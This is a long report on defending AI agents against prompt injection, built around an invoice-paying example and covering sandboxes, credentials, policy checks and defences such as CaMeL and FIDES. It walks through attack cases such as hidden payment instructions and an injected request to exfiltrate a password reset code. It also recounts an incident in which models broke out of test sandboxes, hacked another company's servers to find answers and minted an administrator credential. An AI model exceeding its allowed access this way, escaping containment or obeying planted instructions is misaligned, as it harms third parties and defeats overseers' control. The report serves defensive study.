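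- **Deployment:** Organisations should start with narrow access and little autonomy, and widen both in stages. Continuous evaluation should tell them when to expand and when to pull back. An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a person.
- **Operation:** Organisations should monitor the agent, keep its privileges to the minimum and require human approval for high-impact actions. The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and never the agent.

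The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want organisations to grade each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily they could reverse it. The invoice company's grading might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm from a hijack | Can the company reverse it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an invoice into a draft | A wrong figure in the draft | Yes | Agent acts alone |
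| Pay a supplier's existing account | A false or duplicate payment to a known supplier | Usually, if the supplier is honest | Agent acts alone up to a limit |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to the attacker | The record, yes; the money, perhaps not | A person decides |
| Email a new outside address | Contracts or bank details leak | No | A person decides, or the agent lacks this power |

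The table leaves out likelihood, which is the least helpful of the three criteria here. A company can estimate how often an agent will make a particular mistake, but an attacker who hijacks the agent will choose whichever available action benefits them most, so an action the agent almost never takes in normal work may be the most likely one in an attack.

Widening autonomy in stages has a similar weakness. A few months of drafting payments would show the company whether the agent reads invoices correctly. They would show much less about how well it resists attacks, because successful attacks come in clusters and the company may not have faced one yet. Stages are still worthwhile, since they keep early losses small and give staff time to learn how the agent behaves.

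The guidance is also not entirely consistent. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also recommend that high-stakes actions require approval from both a person and several agents. They may mean that an agent can contribute to a high-stakes task if it cannot complete the dangerous step alone. That would be a sensible rule, but it is looser than their main advice.

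The NCSC has since issued its own interim advice, ahead of formal guidance, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it wants organisations to start by asking how much autonomy a system needs, and to keep checking whether that level still fits the risk they are willing to take. In an earlier article, which New Business republished, the NCSC said that an organisation that cannot understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions is not ready to deploy it.

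### Do these rules forbid the useful agents?

Taken literally, "low-risk and non-sensitive" excludes an assistant that answers email, a coding agent with access to private software, and the invoice agent. Bowley thinks people underestimate how much even the trifecta restricts, and he counts invoices as private data (*Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*). Meta concedes that its rule doesn't suit some uses in high demand, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

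Strict rules can also backfire. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may drive people to less governed tools. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in this argument, but the danger is real. If the company bans the invoice agent and a clerk connects the accounts mailbox to a personal assistant instead, the company faces the same risk without any limits on it.

The best reply to the objection is that a company can often make a task low-risk. OpenAI suggests looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome it can cause before an independent person or system has to make another decision. An agent that can pay up to €5,000 to accounts on file and an agent that can pay any sum to anyone both "handle invoices", but only the second can ruin the company. On this view, the agencies' advice restricts what agents can do on their own more than the kinds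 of work they can help with.

This reply is much stronger for payments than for secrets. A company can cap a payment at €5,000, but it has no comparable way to limit the harm from a leaked medical record. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends an email does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop them from leaking by another permitted route. Where private data is at stake, the company will often have to remove one element of the trifecta entirely.

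### What a cap is worth

A simple sum shows how much a limit can change the decision. If *n* is the number of poisoned emails a year, *p* the chance that each one hijacks the agent, and *L* the loss from each hijack, then

expected annual loss = *n* × *p* × *L*.

The invoice agent receives 240 poisoned emails a year. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for the best model in Gray Swan's competition, the company should expect 1.2 hijacks a year on average. At €400,000 each, they would cost €480,000 a year. If the company caps the loss from each hijack at €5,000, the expected loss falls to €6,000 a year. That may well be less than the agent saves in wages, or less than the clerks already lose to fake invoices.

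To get the same reduction from a better model, the company would need one that followed the injected instructions in only one of every 16,000 poisoned emails. Tests of the usual size are too small to confirm such a rate, but the company can set the cap itself and check that it works.

However, the cap must apply to the total that the agent can pay out before a person checks the account, and ordinary software outside the model must enforce it. If the company limits only the size of each payment, a hijacked agent can still lose the full €400,000 by making 80 payments of €5,000.

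### Where the sum misleads

Nobody knows the true values of *n* and *p*. At a success rate of 0.1%, the uncapped agent would lose an average of €96,000 a year. At 8.5%, the rate for the weakest model in the competition, it would lose more than €8 million. Published rates may not narrow this range much. Willison recounts in *New prompt injection papers* that Nasr and colleagues beat 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The joint guidance warns that immature evaluations make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A company would do better to calculate the loss at several rates and be suspicious of any plan it could afford only at the lowest.

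The average loss also doesn't show how bad a single year can be. Even if the attempts are independent, the uncapped agent has a 12% chance of three or more hijacks, which would cost at least €1.2 million. If the emails instead arrive in 12 campaigns of 20, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is still €480,000, but the worst years are worse. The company loses nothing in about 94% of years and €8 million in most of the others, unless somebody stops the agent partway through. A large company might absorb that loss, but a small one would close. Both need to compare the worst plausible loss with what they could survive, as well as the average loss with what the agent saves them.

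The €400,000 is the company's own money, so the sum also leaves out losses to others, such as a supplier that cannot pay its staff while the two firms argue about a missing payment, or people whose data the agent has sent to a stranger. A deployer that considers only its own losses will accept more risk than they would.

A regulator or an insurer may make its largest error by adding up many companies' losses as if they were independent. Suppose 1,000 companies all run the same invoice agent with the €5,000 cap. Their combined expected loss is €6 million a year, and if hijacks struck them independently, the actual total would usually be close to that. If they all received the same 12 campaigns and the same attack worked on every copy of the agent, they would lose nothing in most years and €100 million in a bad one. A bad year of this kind is the wave of breaches that David C fears, and no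 single company could predict it from its own expected loss of €6,000.

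## Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

A €5,000 cap on payments protects the invoice company only if a hijacked agent has no other way to pay. An agent that runs on the clerk's computer might find a saved password for the bank's website and pay from there, bypassing the tool that enforces the cap. The company therefore has to limit what the agent can reach before the agent acts.

### What each layer stops

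A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. The operating system usually enforces these limits on the running program, so they apply no matter what the model outputs. Anthropic contrasts this with the permission rules in its coding agent, Claude Code, which check the text of a command before it runs. A command can do more than its text suggests, but the sandbox still limits what it can reach.

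File isolation stops a hijacked agent from altering files outside the folders it works in, such as settings files that start other programs. If the sandbox also restricts reading, the agent cannot collect passwords and keys stored elsewhere on the machine.

Network limits control where data can go. In a common design, the sandboxed program has no direct network connection, and a separate program called a proxy forwards its requests only to approved addresses. A hijacked agent then cannot send files to the attacker's server or download more of the attacker's software from it. Network limits and file isolation depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, the agent could send out secret keys, and that without file isolation, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

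A third layer separates reading from acting. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. The invoice job, for example, could be split between two agents instead of two sessions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a version for websites. Google's browser agent has one set of sites it may only read and another where it may click or type. The component that approves each site is never exposed to untrusted web content. Google started with a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent can act.

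According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, first installs the software it needs, with access to the network and to any secrets the user has configured. Before the agent starts work, Codex removes the secrets, so a hijacked agent cannot leak them, and by default disconnects from the network.

Denying the agent write access to logs stops an attacker from using it to erase the evidence of a theft, though it does not prevent the theft itself. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs at an insider's request could not have done so under this rule. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that a person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

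### An account of its own

A sandbox limits which systems an agent can reach, and the agent's credentials determine what it can do there. A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to prove who it is. Giving the invoice agent the clerk's login is the easiest setup, but the agent then has all the clerk's rights, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the clerk made a payment. Blocking the login to stop the agent would also lock out the clerk.

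The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys and an entry in a registry that ties it to an approved role. Other systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. The Centre also warns against long-lived keys and keys shared between agents, because anyone who steals one can impersonate a trusted agent for as long as the key works. Credentials should expire when the job is finished, and systems should check the agent's permission at every request.

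Credential expiry mainly helps against theft and does little against a hijack, in which the agent uses its own valid credential moments after reading the poisoned email. Limiting what the credential permits matters more. A credential that allows only a single payment, for a named invoice to the account on file, comes close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. It follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs.

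An agent can also use a credential without seeing it. An optional setting in Claude Code gives commands a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential only in requests to approved addresses. Chrome's password manager can sign the agent in to a site without giving the model the password. A hijacked agent could still misuse the account during the session, but the attacker could not steal the password and use it later.

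These limits would not last if the agent could change them. Coding agents are especially exposed because their permissions are often stored in ordinary files in the folder where they work. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex therefore block changes to important settings files there but let the agent edit the rest of the folder. The Australian Cyber Security Centre would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. It would also require any access one agent passes to another to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

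Suppose a clerk starts an invoice agent, which starts a second agent to check tax numbers. Without a record of how each agent was started, an investigator might find a strange request from an agent that nobody remembers authorising. Worse, the company might cut off the invoice agent and leave the second one running.

The Frontier Model Forum lists agent identity and adjustable privileges among the field's open problems. Existing login standards were designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party, but an agent acts for somebody else and chooses its own steps. Temporary access also suits one-off jobs better than routine ones, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. With the calendar, the user would have to grant access again each morning or leave it in place permanently.

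### How these limits change the invoice agent's worst case

The table adds one protection at a time. Each row includes the protections above it.

| Protection added | Worst result of a hijack |
|---|---|
| None: the agent uses the clerk's login on the clerk's computer | It redirects payments to the attacker and copies files and saved passwords |
| Sandbox and list of permitted destinations | It still redirects payments, and can leak data by email |
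| Own account that cannot change bank details or email new addresses | It makes false or duplicate payments to accounts on file |
| A separate credential for each invoice, worth up to €5,000 | One poisoned email causes one wrong payment of up to €5,000 to a known supplier |
| A separate reading agent with no access to the finance system | The hidden instruction never reaches the paying agent, but a false amount can |

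The sandbox alone does not reduce the €400,000 loss, because the agent is supposed to reach the finance system. Removing the agent's permission to change bank details reduces the loss most. This requires no new technology, but a clerk has to make the changes instead.

Total payments still need a cap when each credential covers a single invoice, because 20 poisoned emails would produce 20 credentials and up to €100,000 in wrong payments. A daily limit is much easier to set if the agent has its own account.

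### What coding and browser agents do by default

Few companies will build their own sandbox, so many will depend on the vendor's default settings. The table compares five products using their makers' documentation. The coding agents are Claude Code as of October 2026, Codex as of June, and the code editor Cursor as of November, from Cursor's *Run Modes*. The browser agents are Chrome's auto browse as of August, from Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and the agent in ChatGPT Atlas as of June, from OpenAI's help pages.

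| Product | Limits by default | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No sandbox until somebody turns it on | Even then, commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials |
| Codex | Commands have no network access and can write only in the project folder | If the user turns on network access, commands can reach any address unless a separate filter is also on |
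| Cursor | Shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, with a built-in list of permitted sites | The agent can read files outside the project, and the list includes sites where anyone can open an account |
| Chrome auto browse | The agent may use only sites relevant to the task and cannot see saved passwords | Those sites can include ones where the user is signed in |
| ChatGPT Atlas | The agent cannot run code, download files or reach other programs and files | It can act on signed-in sites unless the user chooses logged-out mode |

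Codex has the strictest defaults of the three coding agents. It also answers web searches from a stored index by default, which reduces its exposure to newly planted malicious pages, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. But one option turns off both the sandbox and the approval requests. Codex exports records of its activity only if someone enables this, so a company may not find out that an employee has used that option.

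Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, which start other programs. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, under permission rules. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default. An administrator can instead prevent Claude Code from starting without the sandbox, which seems the better setting for a company that relies on it.

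Cursor's list of permitted sites includes github.com and google.com. This is convenient for programmers, who constantly download code from such sites, but attackers can have accounts there too. Anthropic warns its users that allowing a site as broad as github.com can give attackers a way to send out stolen data. Docker's *Default security posture* describes stricter local sandboxes, which block outgoing web traffic unless a rule allows the destination. In October, Cursor added a mode that asks before the agent reads files outside the project, but left the more permissive mode as the default.

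The Atlas browser agent cannot access the user's files, but much of what an attacker wants is in the user's email and other online accounts. An agent that is not signed in to any accounts is much safer but can't do many of the jobs people want it for. Google's Gemini Spark assistant is a partial compromise. It can work in a separate remote browser, where it stops and waits for the user when a site requires a login. For auto browse in general, Google calls monitoring by the user the most important protection and holds the user responsible for what the agent does, which is a heavy burden for someone who wanted to hand off the task.

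Defaults can also differ by customer. In June, OpenAI had Atlas switched off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it, but available to all Business customers by default. It described Atlas to both groups as a beta for evaluation with low-risk data. Organisations without a security team are more likely to accept the default settings, so a cautious default would help them most.

### A test of isolation: OpenAI and Hugging Face

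In July 2026, isolation failed at OpenAI while the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models' actions were supposed to run inside sandboxes with no internet access, and agents on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

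OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. No outsider had planted an instruction, so this was not a prompt injection. Some agents did act on messages from other agents, which looks a little like injection, but all of those agents were OpenAI's own. The incident is still a fair test of isolation, because a sandbox is supposed to contain a program no matter why it misbehaves.

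*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

#### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but Sabin reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the other team's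 observation was, and the evaluations resumed.

The intrusion at Hugging Face began within a week. Hugging Face discovered it before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had already contained the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch.

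#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since moved risky workloads into more isolated sandboxes and added network controls, so that a breach of one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It is also investing in automation that uses its models to test these boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause rule responds most directly to the June incident, when someone had to decide whether to stop while the sandbox was already failing.

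The main model in this incident was a powerful, unreleased OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards and a very large reasoning budget. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings during the same tests. An ordinary invoice agent is therefore unlikely to do this by itself. But OpenAI's figure comes from models that no attacker was directing, so it does not show how well the same protections would work once an attacker had told the agent to break out.

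Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, but the models exploited previously unknown flaws. Most deployers have far less expertise and should assume that their sandboxes have unknown flaws too.

### Harm through permitted channels

Even a perfect sandbox does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing the access it is supposed to have. In an example from OpenAI, an agent researching on the web reads a malicious comment containing instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious website. If the user has connected Gmail and lets the agent browse freely, the agent can do this without escaping the sandbox. OpenAI recommends enabling only the apps that the current task needs, which would block the attack if the research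 did not require email.

A list of permitted websites would also help here, but an agent limited to ten sites is not much use for research. Even a short list can let data out. The email assistant that leaked its users' messages sent them through Google's documents site, which many companies would have put on the list.

Sandboxes also become weaker as people add exceptions, which may each be reasonable but can together leave little of the original protection. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice covers many common programming tools that fail inside its sandbox, including Docker. The user can let such a tool run outside the sandbox, but it then has the user's full access. Anthropic warns that if the exception covers a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it without restrictions.

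A sandbox is still useful because it limits a hijacked agent to a list of channels that the company can examine. The invoice agent, for example, might reach only the mailbox and the finance system. The company can then set rules for each action the agent takes in those systems, such as which accounts it may pay.

A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval requests. Claude Code can run a sandboxed command without asking the user, because the operating system limits the damage it can do. Anthropic says this improves both safety and convenience. That is plausible when the sandbox is strict, but less so when sandboxed commands can read every password file on the computer.

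### What an institution can require and inspect

A regulator, insurer or large customer can inspect an agent's access more easily than it can measure how well a model resists injection. It could start by requiring an inventory that lists each agent's owner, account, tools, credentials and permitted destinations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends regularly comparing the inventory with the agents that are actually running. An inspector can also list the programs that have connected to the finance system and the mail server, then check whether each one is in the inventory. This would reveal unlisted agents, such as a personal AI assistant that a clerk had connected to the accounts mailbox.

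Access reviews should continue after an agent is deployed. In the joint guidance's scenario of the hijacked procurement agent, the organisation had checked the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents had since come to trust its output. A reviewer can compare what each account is allowed to do with what it has done in recent months, and ask the owner to justify any unused permissions. The reviewer should check the settings on the machines as well as the written policy. In Claude Code, for instance, an administrator can force every developer to use the sandbox, but developers can still exempt commands from it, and the administrator has no dedicated setting to prevent this.

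The institution should also ask for evidence that the isolation works. A simple test is to tell the agent to write a file outside its folder and contact an address that is not on the list, then confirm that both attempts fail. The agent has to make the attempts itself. In Claude Code, a command that a person types usually runs outside the sandbox, so typing the commands by hand would not show whether the sandbox works. The tester should also prevent the sandbox from starting and check that the agent refuses to run. OpenAI's experience suggests repeating these tests after every significant change and asking what the agent could reach if the sandbox failed completely.

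Finally, the deployer should show that it can revoke an agent's access quickly. In a drill, staff would disable the agent's account mid-task and measure how long it takes for every connected system to refuse its requests. If the invoice agent can pay €5,000 every two minutes and has no daily limit, an hour's delay could cost the company another €150,000. Staff should also check any agents that the agent has started and any credentials it has created. On 19 July, Sabin reports, another OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

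## Checking each action outside the model

Even with narrow access, the invoice agent can pay suppliers, because that is its job. To stop a hijacked agent from misusing this power, the company can put a policy check between the model and the payment tool. A policy check is ordinary software that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules, so the model can only propose a payment. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) states the principle as "Reasoning proposes. Execution enforces." Even if a planted instruction persuades the model, it cannot change the result when the check compares two account numbers.

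### One payment, step by step

Suppose an invoice for €4,800 arrives with a hidden line giving a new account number for the supplier, and the model follows it.

1. The model outputs a call to the payment tool.
2. The call has four arguments: the supplier, the purchase order number, the amount and the attacker's account number. The software confirms that each is in the right form.
3. The software looks up the supplier's account in the company's own records and compares it with the one in the call.
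4. The numbers differ, so the software refuses the call. No money moves, and the model receives a short reason instead of a receipt.
5. The software writes the time, the agent, the arguments, the rule and the verdict to a log that the agent cannot edit.

The full rule might look like this:

```
check_payment(call):
    supplier = supplier_file.find(call.supplier)
    order    = open_orders.find(call.supplier, call.order_number)
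    if supplier or order is missing:        refuse "no such order"
    if call.account != supplier.account:    refuse "account not on file"
    if call.amount != order.amount_due:     refuse "amount does not match"
    if paid_today + call.amount > 5000:     hold for a person
    otherwise:                              allow
```

The daily total has to come from the software's own records, since a hijacked model could misreport it. The software should also add each payment to the total before sending the money, or two simultaneous calls could both pass. Sharma and Shah propose refusing any action that the rules do not clearly cover.

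In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that a check on an agent's actions must always give the same verdict for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce its decisions. They also want the check to run outside the agent, because an agent that can write code might bypass a check in its own program.

A fixed rule is much easier to verify than a model's resistance to attack. An inspector can read a rule that allows payments only to accounts on file, then try a few forbidden payments to confirm that the software enforces it.

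### Lists of permitted tools and values

The simplest policy check is a list of the tools an agent may call, with limits on the values it may give them. For a fixed job such as paying invoices, staff can write the list once. A general assistant gets a different request each time, so some research systems have the agent's own model write the rules for each one.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this approach on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. One system tested was Progent, in which the model writes a policy for its own tool calls. Attacks still succeeded against 14 of the 15 models, and the policies also obstructed legitimate work. With no attack present, the agents completed 43.8% of their tasks under Progent, compared with 59.4% without a defence.

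Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, uses fixed code rather than a model to write the rules. The code works out from each tool's description which arguments determine whom or what an action affects, such as a payee or an amount, and the system allows the action only if the user's request states those values. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But a clerk who asks an agent to process the morning's invoices has not stated any payee or amount, so CapLite would have to ask about every payment.

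### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Other designs keep untrusted content away from the part of the agent that chooses actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

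| Pattern | How the agent works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
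| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the untrusted text and stores its answers where the planner cannot see them | Make the stored answers wrong |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

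In one example of map-reduce, a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by submitting a fake invoice.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with taint tracking. Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources, and anything derived from it, so that rules can depend on where a value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

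A planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice job, the program might fetch the morning's emails, extract an order number from each, look up the supplier's account and make the payment. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from an email, the interpreter calls a second model, which has no tools and returns the answer as a value. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

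A hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details fails because the program contains no such step, and an email cannot add one. The hidden text can still make the second model return a false account number. If the program tried to use that number in a payment, the number's tag would show that it came from an email, and the policy could refuse the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a payment rule that allows neither the recipient nor the amount to be tainted. Applied strictly, this would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone, because the amounts come from suppliers' emails. The company could take the amount from its own purchase order instead, but strict tracking would still mark it as tainted because the order number used to find it came from the email. The company therefore has to write an exception for amounts that match an open order. With that exception, a poisoned email can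 at worst trigger payment of a genuine order to the right supplier, perhaps before the goods have arrived.

CaMeL normally checks each call just before it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it starts, using a tool that searches every path the program could take. If the tool finds a path that breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and can repair the program. This keeps a long job from being stopped partway through because its last step is forbidden. Because the method simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

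### Labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data comes from, but its planner can decide what to do next as it goes along. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

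*z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

For example, if Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and David may read a price list, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES then enforces two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it does not prevent the hijack.

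These rules would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to do much, because once its model has read a stranger's email, everything the model produces afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. The planner can also have an isolated model answer a question about the text in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The company may decide that one yes-or-no answer is too little to carry an attack and let the planner act on it. That would be reasonable for "Is this an invoice?" but reckless if a yes led straight to a payment.

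On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful attacks against a basic agent and none against FIDES. Without its policy checks, FIDES allowed 21, so hiding the text was not enough. The zero also depends on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but a real company has no list of the places where attackers will write.

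### Rules about a sequence of actions

Some violations are visible only across several steps. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each normal, but an email sent after reading the database may leak customer data. A list of permitted tools cannot detect this because it doesn't account for the agent's earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that take four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done.

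One of their policies requires human approval at an earlier step before a high-risk agent does anything external. Another is for a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential deals from its traders. If an agent has accessed data from one side, the policy blocks it from acting on the other. The software can store a few facts, such as the most sensitive data the agent has accessed and whether anyone has approved the task, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history each time.

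The invoice company needs at least one such rule. Its payment check relies on purchase orders, so if the agent could also create orders, a hijacked agent could create a false one and then pay against it. Each step would pass if checked separately. A rule that no agent may pay against an order created by an agent would prevent this.

Kaptein and colleagues also let a policy return a score between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability of a violation. If policy *j* returns π*ⱼ*, the chance that the action violates at least one policy is

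*v* = 1 − ∏*ⱼ* (1 − π*ⱼ*).

Two policies that return 0.2 and 0.5 therefore give a combined score of 0.6, and the organisation decides at what score to stop the agent. This scoring seems less useful than the plain yes-or-no rules. The formula assumes that the policies are independent, though several may react to the same fact. One of the suggested scores is the sensitivity of the data divided by the highest possible sensitivity, which is not a probability. The paper reports no experiments, and its authors have ties to a company, Kyvvu.

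### What the guarantees leave out

A system like CaMeL can guarantee that planted text will not add an action to the plan, but not that the content of the planned actions will be accurate. Suppose the finance director asks for a weekly report on overdue invoices. A supplier's email could make the reading model leave out a disputed bill, and the agent would then send a false report to the right person. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email makes a summary come out empty. They could block this by also requiring the content of a message to be trusted, but then the agent could not summarise email from strangers.

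Private data can also leak through the choices a program makes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that tags which follow data but ignore branches in the program do not always prevent this. Suppose the invoice program sends a supplier either "approved" or "under review", depending on the answer of a reading model that can also see the company's secret price limit. Planted text could make the model answer yes only if the limit is above €10,000. The message sent would then reveal to the supplier whether the limit is above that amount, even though neither message contains the limit. FIDES has the same gap, which Costa and colleagues accept because closing it would forbid too much ordinary work.

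#### Several agents together

Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents give each other instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information on job applicants from a database agent, then have a messaging agent send a summary on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' information to an outside address.

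The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent therefore planned an extra step and sent the applicants' details to the outsider. The researchers propose sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, with the tags attached. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never when the agents used separate channels.

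The invoice company would face this problem if its reading agent sent the paying agent a free-text note instead of a form with fixed fields. Each field should also keep its tags.

#### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Tasks are hardest to protect when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list or a landlord's letter about a change in rent. CaMeL's program can choose between branches that the planning model wrote in advance, but it cannot add a step in response to the letter. The FIDES planner can open the letter, but it cannot take most consequential actions afterwards. By Costa and colleagues' count, the plan depends on what the agent reads in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Labels cannot distinguish a legitimate instruction from an attack in these cases, because both can arrive in the same kind of document.

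A task can also pass every check and still go wrong. In one banking test, the user wanted a new password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The FIDES planner guessed that a transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, without reading its untrusted description, and changed the password. The guess was right, and changing the password on a guess broke no rule.

### What the checks cost

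In the original 2025 paper on CaMeL, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. Later studies have mostly found larger losses, although they used different models and versions of the benchmark. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. It includes a result from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) for DRIFT, in which a model writes a plan and a list of constraints.

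| Study | Model and tasks | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | All tasks | 84% | 77% (CaMeL) |
| Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o, office tasks | 75.0% | 59.0% (FIDES) |
| Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o, banking tasks | 98.8% | 52.5% (FIDES) |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | 24.9% (CaMeL) |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | 28.1% (CapLite) |
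| Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 45.6% (DRIFT) |

Much of the variation comes from the planning model. Many of the small models Xu and colleagues tested could not reliably write a program for CaMeL to run, and one failed in 68% of its attempts. Security held up much better, with only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeding. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their version tended to lose less of the agent's work as models became more capable, and the loss was modest for the best ones. A company with a good model should therefore not expect to lose half its agent's work, but it should not assume that the 77% figure applies to its own tasks either.

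The checks also take time and money. In Xu and colleagues' tests, CaMeL used about 94,000 tokens per task, more than three times as many as the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters. For agents that operate a computer screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model costs of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES on the same 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Such costs are trivial compared with a €400,000 loss, but they matter for an agent that sorts thousands of routine emails a day.

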